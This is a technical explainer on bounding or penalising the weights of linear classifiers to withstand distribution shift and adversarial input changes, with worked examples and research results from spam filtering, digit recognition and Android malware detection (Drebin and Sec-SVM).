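# Limiting classifier weights as a defence against distribution shift, and what it costs in accuracy

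## Weights, sensitivity and the kinds of distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as an email to "spam" or "legitimate", or a tissue slide to "tumour" or "healthy". Most classifiers learn weights from labelled examples. These weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the input counts towards the answer. The training examples come from a particular place and time, and the data the classifier is later used on often come from another. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it frequently lowers accuracy. One old proposal for limiting the loss, which takes little computation, is to keep the weights small, since a classifier with large weights can change its answer when its input changes only a little. How well this works depends on how one measures "small" and on what has shifted.

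### The score and the margin

The simplest case is the linear classifier. It takes an input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), the features, and computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant offset. A score above the threshold of zero means one class and a score below it means the other. Such classifiers are still in service. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, give the anti-spam filter SpamAssassin as an example, and note that phones and embedded devices favour linear models because they need little memory and processing time.

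A toy spam filter might have three features, the prominence of the words "prize", "invoice" and "urgent", with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and offset b = −1.5. An email with x = (1, 1, 1) gets a score f(x) of 2 − 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the filter classifies it as spam. The margin is y·f(x), where y is the true label, written as +1 or −1. It measures how far a correct score lies from the threshold, and it is negative when the classifier is wrong. If this email is spam, its margin is 1.5.

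### How far a change in the input can move the score

Let the features of that email change by some amounts δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃). The offset cancels, and the score changes by w·δ. To say how large this can get, one needs a single number for the size of w and another for the size of δ. Such a number is a norm, and three of them matter here. For w = (2, −1, 2):

- the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5;
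- the l2 norm, the root of the sum of squares, is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3;
- the l-infinity norm, the largest absolute value, is 2.

The argument for limiting weights then fits in one line:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖\* · ‖δ‖.

The change in score is at most the size of the input change times ‖w‖\*, the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the standard definition, in which the dual norm is the largest value w·δ can reach when δ has size at most one. The l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. So the weight norm that matters depends on the kind of input change the classifier must withstand.

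| Measure of the input change | Weight norm that sets the sensitivity | Its value for w = (2, −1, 2) | Smallest change that takes the score from 1.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (largest move of any one feature) | l1 | 5 | 0.3 in every feature |
| l2 (straight-line distance) | l2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| l1 (all the moves added up) | l-infinity | 2 | 0.75 in total |

The last column is the margin divided by the dual norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this quotient as the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's threshold.

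The rows can require quite different weights. If every feature may drift slightly, many small weights are as dangerous as a few large ones. For example, a thousand weights of 0.01 have an l1 norm of 10, so a move of 0.1 in every feature can shift the score by 1. If a spammer instead wants to alter as few words as possible, the largest single weight determines the damage per altered word. Demontis and colleagues explain that spreading the weights evenly forces the spammer to alter more words. An l1 penalty tends to make the weights less even, leaving a few non-zero and setting the rest to zero.

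The Lipschitz constant of a model is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. For a linear score it equals the dual norm of w exactly, because some direction of change always attains the bound. A neural network has many layers of weights with nonlinear steps between them, so no single weight vector gives its Lipschitz constant, but the same reasoning applies. Zhao shows that if the right class's lead over each rival class exceeds ε times that lead's Lipschitz constant, no input change of size ε can alter the decision. Zhao adds that constants valid for the whole input space are often much too loose to be useful.

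### Why the size of the weights means nothing alone

Dividing every weight and the offset in the toy filter by ten doesn't change its decision on any possible email. The weights become (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), and all three norms fall by a factor of ten. But the email's score also falls, from 1.5 to 0.15, so it still takes a change of 0.3 in every feature to reach the threshold. The smaller norms make the filter look ten times less sensitive, but sensitivity depends on the weight norm relative to the margin.

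A penalty on weights can still have an effect, because the training loss usually fixes their scale. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is zero for an example once its margin reaches 1. Shrinking all the weights would push margins back below 1 and raise the loss. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the smallest weights that keep every margin at 1 or more give the classifier whose threshold lies farthest from the nearest example. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* sets out this equivalence. Beyond that point, a stronger penalty shrinks the margins along with the weights, and the ratio of margin to weight size need not improve. In the extreme, all the weights are zero, and the filter is insensitive to changes in an email but useless, because it gives every email the same answer.

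The rescaling problem is worse in neural networks. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their internal signals to a standard spread. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by any positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged. An l2 penalty on those weights therefore makes them smaller without making the learned function any simpler. It mainly changes the effective learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. Under plain gradient descent, this rate is the nominal learning rate divided by the squared l2 norm of the weights, so smaller weights mean larger effective steps. Small weights in a normalised network are therefore no evidence that it is insensitive to its inputs.

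### Penalty, bound and weight decay

Engineers limit weights in three ways. A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss, so that training minimises loss(w) + λ‖w‖, where a larger λ penalises large weights more strongly. A weight bound leaves the loss unchanged but restricts training to weights with ‖w‖ ≤ μ. With the l-infinity norm, this bound caps the absolute value of every weight, and one can also cap only a chosen set of weights. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

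For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, penalties and bounds are close to interchangeable. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, explain that the two methods give the same set of solutions as λ and μ vary over their ranges. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) states conditions for exchanging one for the other. The loss and the norm must be convex, minima must exist, the constraint must satisfy a mild regularity condition, and training without the bound must reach a lower loss. A bound loose enough to admit the unrestricted solution changes nothing and corresponds to λ = 0.

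However, no formula converts λ into μ; the match depends on the data. Bach and colleagues also report that small changes in λ usually have little effect on performance, whereas small changes in μ can matter, so penalties tend to be easier to tune. The equivalence is not guaranteed for neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − d at each step, for some small d, and then takes the usual step down the gradient of the loss with learning rate α. For plain gradient descent, this is known to be identical to training with the l2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂², with λ = d/α. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that the two differ for Adam, a popular training method that rescales the gradient for each weight by that weight's past gradients. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with a history of large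 gradients shrink less than they would under true decay. This mattered in practice because common software libraries offered the l2 penalty under the name "weight decay". On small-image recognition tasks, Loshchilov and Hutter found that true decay gave Adam a test error about 15 percent lower, in relative terms, than the penalty did.

### Overfitting and shift are separate problems

Engineers introduced these limits to reduce overfitting, not to defend against distribution shift. An overfitted model fits the accidents of its training sample and then does worse on fresh examples from the same source. According to *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), earlier research on penalties dealt mainly with limiting the complexity of the functions a classifier could learn, and researchers studying robust classification had not tried to connect robustness with penalties.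 The paper connected the two for one family of linear classifiers by considering worst-case changes in the inputs.

Preventing overfitting is also not the main reason for using weight decay in large networks today. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) argues that modern training sets are large enough to make overfitting unlikely, and that weight decay is useful because it stabilises training and lowers the final loss. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested the stability claim in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* and found that decay slows the growth of the loss's curvature during training, though its further effects differ between types of network. These training benefits do not show whether weight decay helps or hurts on shifted data.

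Separating the claims requires two measurements. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on fresh data from the same source as the training data. Shifted accuracy, which many papers call out-of-distribution accuracy, is accuracy on data from a changed source. Zhao writes the error on the changed source as the error on the original source plus an extra term for the change. Overfitting affects the error on the original source, so a penalty that corrects overfitting may raise both accuracies without affecting the extra term.

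The accuracy loss from a weight limit is the difference in in-distribution accuracy between the limited model and an equally well tuned model without the limit. Both need to be well tuned because almost any penalty looks good compared with a badly trained model. Suppose a model scores 95 percent in distribution and 78 percent after a shift, and adding a penalty changes these scores to 93 and 82 percent. The accuracy loss is two points, and the gain in shifted accuracy is four.

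### What can shift

The sensitivity inequality concerns a single input that changes slightly while its correct label stays the same. Some real distribution shifts fit this description much better than others.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night, when brightness and contrast are different but what counts as a pedestrian is the same. In the Camelyon17 data, a classifier learns to detect tumours on tissue slides from three hospitals and is then tested on slides from another, where staining and sample collection may differ. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured 95.2 percent in-distribution accuracy for standard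 training on this task and 78.3 percent at the new hospital. The case for small weights is strongest for this kind of shift, provided the change in the inputs is small in the chosen norm. The change from day to night alters almost every pixel by a lot, and for a change of that size the inequality may permit almost any score.

**The mix of groups changes.** Each input may look just like some training example, and only the proportions differ. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes satellite images in which a model must identify how people use the land. Its example model reaches 55.3 percent accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8 percent on images from Africa, so overall accuracy would fall if the share of African images rose. For such problems, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the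 accuracy on the predefined group the classifier handles worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, Li and colleagues found 92.4 percent in-distribution accuracy and 50.5 percent in the worst group. Because no input has moved, δ is zero and the inequality can't account for the drop in accuracy. Weight limits could help here only by changing what the classifier learns about rare groups.

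In concept shift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of revised treatment protocols, after which the same patient features lead to different outcomes. Keeping the classifier's score steady doesn't help here, because its old answer is now wrong. At best, limiting the weights can keep the classifier from relying heavily on features whose relationship to the outcome is likely to change, which requires some idea of which features those are.

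**A shortcut breaks.** A shortcut feature predicts the label in training, but afterwards that link disappears or reverses. Zhao gives a minimal two-feature model. The sign of the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and equals the label with probability p, which varies between sources. If p is 0.95 in training and 0.1 in use, a classifier that relies only on the shortcut drops from 95 percent accuracy to 10, while one that relies on the core feature loses no accuracy. When the shortcut flips, the score changes by twice the shortcut's weight, so a small total norm gives little protection if most of it comes from that weight. Limiting the norm may even do harm. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes reliance on shortcuts to the tendency of standard training to favour large margins.

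These kinds overlap. In CelebA, blond men are both a rare group and the group for which gender is a misleading shortcut to hair colour. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* studied 143,049 patients across seven Toronto hospitals and detected shifts from changes in demographics, hospital type, sources of admission and laboratory tests. Some shifts barely reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of their collection for this reason, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. They also warn that results from one kind of shift may not carry over to another, citing a method that made models more robust on a standard vision dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

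## A linear classifier whose inputs can change by a bounded amount

For linear classifiers, the argument for small weights is based on a theorem that preparing for the worst bounded change in the inputs amounts to penalising a norm of the weights. Versions of the theorem differ in what may change: each input may move by up to the same small amount, the training inputs may move by a limited total amount, or the whole distribution may move.

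### Every input moves a little

Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear classifier, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). This is close to zero when the margin y·f(x) is large and positive, and it grows almost in a straight line as the margin becomes more negative. Suppose an adversary may add to each input any change δ of size at most ε, without altering the correct label. The margin becomes

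y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·(w·δ).

By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ lies between −ε‖w‖\* and ε‖w‖\*, and some δ attains each end of that range. The smallest margin the adversary can produce is therefore y·f(x) − ε‖w‖\*. Since the loss rises as the margin falls, the worst loss is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖\*)).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this formula for the case where each feature may move by up to ε, which makes ‖w‖\* the l1 norm. The worst change moves every feature by ε, against the sign of its weight if the label is +1 and with the sign if the label is −1. For the spam email with margin 1.5 and weights (2, −1, 2), a move of 0.1 in every feature can cut the margin to 1.0, which raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.31. For a deep network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, a similar derivation gives an upper bound on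 the worst loss but usually not its exact value.

In this formula the weight norm sits inside the loss, whereas an ordinary penalty is added outside it. The difference matters most for examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin. If ε‖w‖\* is 0.5, the worst change adds about 0.00003 to the loss of an example with margin 10, but almost 0.5 to the loss of one with margin −10. An ordinary penalty of the same strength adds 0.5 in both cases. It never underestimates the worst-case loss, because the logistic loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of margin lost, but it can greatly overestimate it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a reason to train directly on the worst-case loss, since the penalty on the weights can then shrink once the margins are large.

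Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disagreed, arguing that the pressure fades only for confident correct answers, which are possible only when ε is small. They found that with a larger ε, most examples stayed on the steep part of the loss for much of training, so the norm kept acting like an ordinary penalty.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression on telling handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. Their classifier had an error rate of 1.6 percent on ordinary images and 99 percent when every pixel could change by up to 0.25, because an adversary can make the small effects of all 784 pixels add up. On the same task, Galloway and colleagues added an l2 penalty and started training from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Their classifier had an error rate of 4 percent on ordinary images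 and 59 percent on altered ones. The error rate was thus 2.4 points higher on ordinary images and 40 points lower on altered images. That is a good tradeoff, but with two classes, a 59 percent error rate is still worse than random guessing.

### A budget shared by all the training examples

Letting every example move as far as possible at once is a harsh assumption. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, instead gave the whole training set a single budget c, so that the sizes of all the changes add up to at most c. Support vector machines are classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. For any linear classifier, the worst hinge loss, summed over the training examples, is then exactly

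training loss + c‖w‖\*.

The first half of the proof shows that a budget of c can raise the hinge loss by at most c‖w‖\*, because it can remove at most that much margin in total and each unit of margin lost adds at most one unit of loss. The second half shows that an adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on an example that the classifier already gets wrong. That example is on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so each unit of margin it loses adds a full unit of loss.

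This second half explains the theorem's main condition, that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. If one does separate it, there may be no misclassified example to attack. An example with margin 3 must lose 2 units of margin before its hinge loss rises, so the penalty can overstate the damage. The theorem also requires the set of changes allowed to each example to be bounded and symmetric, which holds for all three norms used here.

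If each of m examples had its own budget of c instead of sharing one, the matching penalty could be as large as m·c, which is a thousand times stronger for a training set of a thousand examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that this difference is why ordinary penalised classifiers often beat classifiers built for a separate worst case in each example when the disturbance is neutral noise.

The result applies to distribution shift because we can treat the test examples as disturbed copies of the training examples. If the total disturbance is at most c, the penalty limits how much higher the hinge loss can be on the test set than on the training set, even if the two sets come from different sources. However, c and the right norm are hard to know in advance. Xu and colleagues propose splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the size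 and direction of the disturbance. But this measures only the variation within the training source. If the training data are tissue slides from three hospitals, for example, it might miss a staining method that only a fourth hospital uses.

### All distributions within a transport distance

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, described the shift as a change in the distribution itself. They measured it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another if moving some probability costs its amount times the distance it travels. Moving a tenth of the examples by 2 units costs 0.2, and so does moving all of them by 0.2. If labels cannot change, the worst average logistic loss over all distributions within distance ε of the training data is

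average training loss + ε‖w‖\*.

This is ordinary penalised logistic regression, with the norm outside the loss. Engineers usually choose the penalty strength λ by trial and error, but here it is the size of the shift the classifier should withstand.

The sum is an upper limit for the same reason as before: each unit of transport removes at most ‖w‖\* of margin, and each unit of margin lost adds at most one to the loss. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) constructs a family of distributions that come arbitrarily close to this limit. With 1,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, one such distribution leaves 999 examples in place and moves one hundredth of the last example's probability 10,000 units in the most damaging direction. The probability moved is 0.00001, so the transport, which is probability times distance, is exactly 0.1.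 That far out, the loss grows almost linearly with distance, and the average loss rises by nearly ε‖w‖\*. Moving a smaller probability even further brings the rise closer still to ε‖w‖\*.

No hospital or spam filter will encounter a shift like this one, and it hardly affects accuracy, since only one input in 100,000 has moved. The theorem is about average loss, but the shifts that harm accuracy most are those that push the inputs closest to the threshold just across it. The 2015 paper calculates the worst error rate separately. In its example on Ionosphere, a standard dataset, a radius of about 0.05 was compatible with any error rate from 0 to 19 percent.

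The exact formula also depends on several assumptions:

- **Inputs can take any real value.** Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the sliver cannot travel far, and the formula may overstate the worst loss. Yes-or-no features cause a similar problem. *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* (2022) constructs a case with one numerical and one binary feature in which no penalised logistic regression reproduces the worst-case loss. *It's All in the Mix* (2023) extends this limit to other classification and regression problems.
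- **The loss has a limited slope.** The squared loss, common in regression, gets steeper without end. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) shows that the dual norm then enters inside the square, so the worst case is no longer the training loss plus a simple penalty.
- **Labels are exact and cannot flip.** Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this belief untenable in most applications. If labels can flip at a finite cost, an extra term appears that penalises very confident correct answers on the training data.

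The transport result is closely related to the shared budget. Suppose that examples can move by ε on average, but only as a whole. For the hinge loss on data that no linear classifier separates, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the worst loss is the same as in the transport result. For the logistic loss, the transport formula gives only an upper limit, because that loss's slope approaches its maximum far from the threshold but never reaches it.

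In the 2015 paper's experiments on six classification tasks, penalised logistic regression was 0.2 to 1.3 points more accurate than the plain version, and allowing for label flips added another 0.3 to 1.0 points. The training and test examples came from the same datasets, so these in-distribution gains show that the penalty reduced overfitting, not that it protected against a shift.

Simulations in the same paper show how small the useful radius can be. Accuracy rose with the radius until the set of distributions was large enough to include the true one with high confidence, then fell. The radius needed for 95 percent confidence was about 0.2 with 10 training examples but only 0.003 with 1,000. In another simulation, with 100 training examples and features that had a standard deviation of 1, a radius of 0.1 was enough to drive all the weights to roughly zero. A radius chosen to cover sampling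 error may therefore be far too small for a real change of source, and one large enough for that change may leave no usable classifier.

### Matching the norm to the shift

According to all three results, the penalty on the weights should be the dual of the norm that measures the input change. This penalty is the largest absolute weight if a few features may change a lot, and the sum of the absolute weights if all features may change a little.

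Demontis and colleagues tested the first case on spam and on malicious PDF files. They described emails by the presence or absence of 200 words and PDF files by counts of 114 keywords, and simulated attackers who changed as few of these features as possible. Among support vector machines with different penalties, the one with an l-infinity penalty lost detection performance most slowly as the attackers made more changes. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied a related idea, bounding every weight, to Android malware detection.

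In the PDF test, a classifier trained with a mixture of l1 and l-infinity penalties withstood the attack better than an ordinary support vector machine, even though its weights were less even. The norms do not explain this result. Demontis and colleagues attribute it to a limit on the attackers, who could add keywords to a file but could not easily remove them without breaking it. A norm measures increases and decreases in the same way, so it cannot represent such a limit.

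The handwritten digits are an example of the second case, since every pixel may change slightly. Galloway and colleagues compared l1 and l2 penalties of equal nominal strength. Both gave about 4 percent errors on ordinary images, but on altered images the l1 penalty gave 43 percent errors and the l2 penalty gave 64 percent. They also trained a classifier on the worst-case images themselves. It made about 4 percent errors on ordinary images and 29 percent on altered ones, which looks much better than the result with either penalty.

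Galloway and colleagues then tried a different alteration, setting a small number of pixels to full brightness where the weights were most extreme. This reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to chance. A classifier with no defence coped well with the same alteration, so preparing for one kind of shift had made the defended classifier more vulnerable to another. A classifier with an l2 penalty coped reasonably well with both kinds. They note that dead pixels in a camera could have a similar effect without an attacker.

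The matching rule has exceptions even in theory. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) analyses linear models with very many features and training examples. It finds that the best penalty is often the dual norm, and that the choice of penalty matters more as the changes to the inputs get larger. But when the dual norm is l1, the best penalty can move gradually from l2 to l1 as the changes grow, so an l2 penalty may be better for small changes.

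A norm also depends on the units of the features. Measuring a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies that feature by a thousand, so the same ε allows a much smaller real change. Engineers often rescale all features to the same spread before training. Xu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming larger disturbances in the features that vary more. This is often sensible for noise, but a feature that barely varied in training may change the most after a shift.

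### An example with three features

A small example shows that the shape of the shift matters a lot. Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and three features each equal +1 or −1. Feature 1 agrees with the label 95 percent of the time, and features 2 and 3 each agree 80 percent of the time. Their errors are independent given the label. With weights (3, 0, 0), the classifier follows feature 1 alone and is right 95 percent of the time. With weights (1, 1, 1), it follows the majority and is right 94.4 percent of the time.

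| Situation | Accuracy with weights (3, 0, 0) | Accuracy with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 94.4% |
| Feature 1 becomes random | 50% | 80% |
| Features 2 and 3 become random | 95% | 72.5% |

Both weight vectors have an l1 norm of 3, so a penalty on that norm is the same for both. The l-infinity norm is 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

Training shows the same contrast. With unlimited data and no limit on the weights, logistic regression would learn weights of about (2.94, 1.39, 1.39). Features 2 and 3 have a combined weight of 2.77, which is less than feature 1's weight, so the classifier makes the same decisions as (3, 0, 0). If no weight may exceed 1, the best weights are (1, 1, 1). If the l1 norm may not exceed 1.5, the best weights are (1.5, 0, 0), and the classifier again uses only feature 1.

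The l1 bound changes none of the classifier's decisions, while the cap on each weight lowers in-distribution accuracy by 0.6 points. The cap raises accuracy by 30 points if feature 1 fails and lowers it by 22.5 points if the other two fail.

The accuracy lost with even weights depends on how good the other features are. If features 2 and 3 are right only 70 percent of the time, even weights give 88.9 percent accuracy before the shift, a loss of 6.1 points, and 70 percent once feature 1 becomes random. Suppose that is the only possible shift. Even weights then have the higher expected accuracy if the chance of the shift is above about 2 percent with the better features, or above about 23 percent with the weaker ones.

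The transport theorem gives little help with this choice. For feature 1 to become random, it must flip from right to wrong in 45 percent of the examples. Each flip is a move of 2, so the distance, summed over all features, is 0.9. Even weights have an average logistic loss of 0.21 on the original data, so the theorem's upper bound on the loss after the shift is 0.21 + 0.9 = 1.11, while the actual loss is 0.46. A classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of 0.69 on any data, so the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the one obtained by ignoring the input. The 80 percent accuracy is possible because features 2 and 3 still predict the label, which the bound does not reflect.

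When features 2 and 3 become random, the distance is 1.2. A penalty of that strength on the largest weight would set all three weights to zero and make the classifier no better than chance. An engineer who knew which features were going to fail could drop them and keep 95 percent accuracy. The penalty does so much worse because it has to cover every shift of that size, including those that ruin feature 1. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar criticism of broad sets of possible distributions, which can lead to overly pessimistic models built for implausible worst cases. A weight penalty guarantees a limit on the loss for any shift within its budget. If the real shift is larger, or has a shape that the norm describes poorly, the guarantee may fail or be too loose to use, and whether the penalty helps depends on which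 features still work.

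## Android malware detection with a bound on every weight

Researchers first limited the influence of single features in spam filters and digit recognisers. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, pointed out that a word such as "hurricane" may be a reliable sign of spam in the training emails but disappear from spam soon afterwards. A camera that loses pixels causes the same problem. A classifier that puts most of its weight on one such feature will fail when the feature disappears, even if it was very accurate before. Later work on Android malware addressed this problem by setting a hard limit on every weight.

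### Training for features that disappear

Globerson and Roweis treated a missing feature as one whose value becomes zero. Each feature contributes y·w_j·x_j to an example's margin, so if K features may disappear, the worst case is losing the K largest contributions. Their method, FDROP, minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − margin + K largest contributions),

where the sum runs over the training examples and C sets how much errors count against the l2 penalty. In the toy spam filter with weights (2, −1, 2), the email with margin 1.5 gets a contribution of 2 from the word "prize". Without that word the margin is −0.5, so the filter lets the email through. With K = 1, FDROP therefore gives this email a loss of 1.5, whereas ordinary training gives it a loss of zero.

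Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with an ordinary support vector machine on 12 pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 training images per digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, FDROP's error rate rose more slowly. On a public spam dataset with 57 terms, FDROP made fewer errors even before they deleted any words. They suggested that the spam had changed over time or that the ordinary classifier had overfitted. On a second spam collection, FDROP's advantage lasted until about 20 words were missing, after which neither classifier did better than calling every email legitimate.

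These tests favoured both methods in one respect, because Globerson and Roweis chose K using validation examples that had lost as many features as the test examples, which tuned the methods to the size of the shift. The best K was smaller than the number of missing features, because random deletions do less harm than the worst possible ones. For example, when 50 pixels were missing from images of 4s and 7s, error was lowest at K = 25.

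*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) combined training for missing features with an l-infinity bound nine years before Sec-SVM. Dekel and Shamir argued that an l2 penalty still lets a classifier put most of its weight on the best feature, and that an l1 penalty encourages this even more. To illustrate the danger, they created examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels, and then added two features that exactly copied the resulting label.

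When one copy was missing from the test data, both Dekel and Shamir's classifier and an ordinary support vector machine made no errors, because the label could still be read from the other copy. When both were missing, the ordinary classifier's error rate was 47.7 percent, close to guessing, and theirs was 22 percent. About 20 percent was the best possible in that case, since a fifth of the labels were random flips. However, Dekel and Shamir had set up their method to treat the two copies as ten times as important as the other features and to allow for both disappearing. The test also didn't separate the effect of the bound from that of training for missing features.

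### Spreading the weight in spam filters

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weight over more features without predicting which ones would fail. In one version, they train several linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and average the weights. When a subset lacks a strong feature, its classifier compensates by giving the weaker features larger weights than they would get in a single classifier trained on all the features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, report that Kolcz and Teo supported this reasoning with intuition and some experimental results. SpamAssassin's developers had a similar worry about learned weights and adjusted theirs by hand to make the filter more robust.

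Biggio and colleagues tested the averaging idea on emails from 2007, training on 20,000 and testing on the next 20,000 to arrive. They also tried bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the emails instead of a random subset of the features. Their accuracy measure covered only false alarm rates up to 10 percent and had a maximum of 0.1. A single support vector machine scored 0.0993, and the bagged versions scored between 0.0995 and 0.0997, so bagging did not reduce accuracy on ordinary email. Bagging raised the evenness of the weights from 0.233 to as much as 0.274, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means all weights are equal in size.

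Biggio and colleagues then simulated spammers who knew the weights and could change a limited number of words. Bagging always made the filters more robust. Training on random feature subsets made the support vector machine's weights slightly more even in some settings, but never made the classifier more robust.

### From Drebin to Sec-SVM

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, described a malware detector that can run on an Android phone. Drebin examines an app's files without running the app. It extracts four sets of features from the manifest, the file where an app declares the permissions and hardware it needs. It extracts another four from the compiled code, including network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each feature is 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The original data had about 545,000 features.

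Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight per feature, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains. In tests with 5,560 malicious apps, Drebin detected 94 percent of the malware while raising false alarms on 1 percent of harmless apps. It also explains each warning by listing the features that added most to the score.

Demontis and colleagues asked how much a malware author could lower an app's score by changing a few of its features. They named their answer Sec-SVM, short for "secure support vector machine". Let x be the original app and x′ a version with K changed features. Because every feature is 0 or 1, the l1 distance between them is exactly K. Changing feature j can lower the score by at most |w_j|, so the total drop is at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Dividing by K gives

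[f(x) − f(x′)] / K ≤ (sum of the K largest |w_j|) / K ≤ max |w_j| = ‖w‖_∞.

This is the earlier sensitivity inequality for changes measured in the l1 norm. Dividing all the weights by their l1 norm makes classifiers with different scales comparable. The largest absolute weight then lies between 1/d, when all d weights are equal in size, and 1, when only one feature has a nonzero weight. With 10,000 features, the lower limit is 0.0001.

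Sec-SVM keeps the ordinary training objective of a support vector machine and adds a box constraint, which limits each weight to an interval:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x)),
subject to lower_j ≤ w_j ≤ upper_j for every feature j.

Demontis and colleagues preferred bounding each weight to using an l-infinity penalty because it allows tighter limits on the weights of features that malware authors can change more easily. In their experiments, though, they used one upper and one lower limit for all features.

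The box constraint keeps the problem convex and adds only one simple operation to training, the projection step. After each small step down the gradient, calculated from a random subset of the apps, the algorithm moves any weight outside its interval to the nearest end. If the upper limit is 0.5 and a gradient step takes a weight from 0.48 to 0.57, the projection step sets it to 0.5. Training continues until the objective almost stops changing.

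### Choosing the bounds

Ordinary validation would tend to favour loose bounds, since the validation data come from the same source as the training data and contain no deliberately altered apps. Demontis and colleagues therefore chose the bounds that maximised

A + 0.01 · S.

A is the detection rate at 1 percent false alarms on unmodified apps. S measures detection of altered malware, averaged over simulated attacks that change from one feature up to a maximum number. They compared the nine combinations of upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. For this they used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and uses each in turn for validation.

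With a factor of 0.01, raising the average detection of altered malware by 50 points justifies losing at most half a point on unmodified malware. The small loss of accuracy is therefore partly a result of the rule, and a larger factor could have led to tighter bounds and a larger loss. However, all the available combinations included a bound, and even the loosest capped weights at 1, well below the largest weights of the unrestricted classifier.

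The bounds allowed larger weights for features that indicate malware than for those that indicate a harmless app. This suits the problem because attackers can add features more easily than remove them, as with PDF files. A single l-infinity penalty cannot reflect this difference.

### Results on altered malware

The main dataset contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and benign if none did. They averaged results over ten runs. In each run they drew 60,000 apps at random, used half for training and half to simulate attackers with incomplete knowledge, and tested on the remaining apps. They kept only the 10,000 features, out of more than a million, whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps. This hardly affected Drebin's accuracy.

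They compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary classifier and with an average of 50 support vector machines, each trained on random subsets of the apps and features. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 for the ordinary classifier, 1 for the average and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, simulated attackers who knew all the weights had to change only two features to cut the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 60 percent, but fifteen to cut Sec-SVM's that far.

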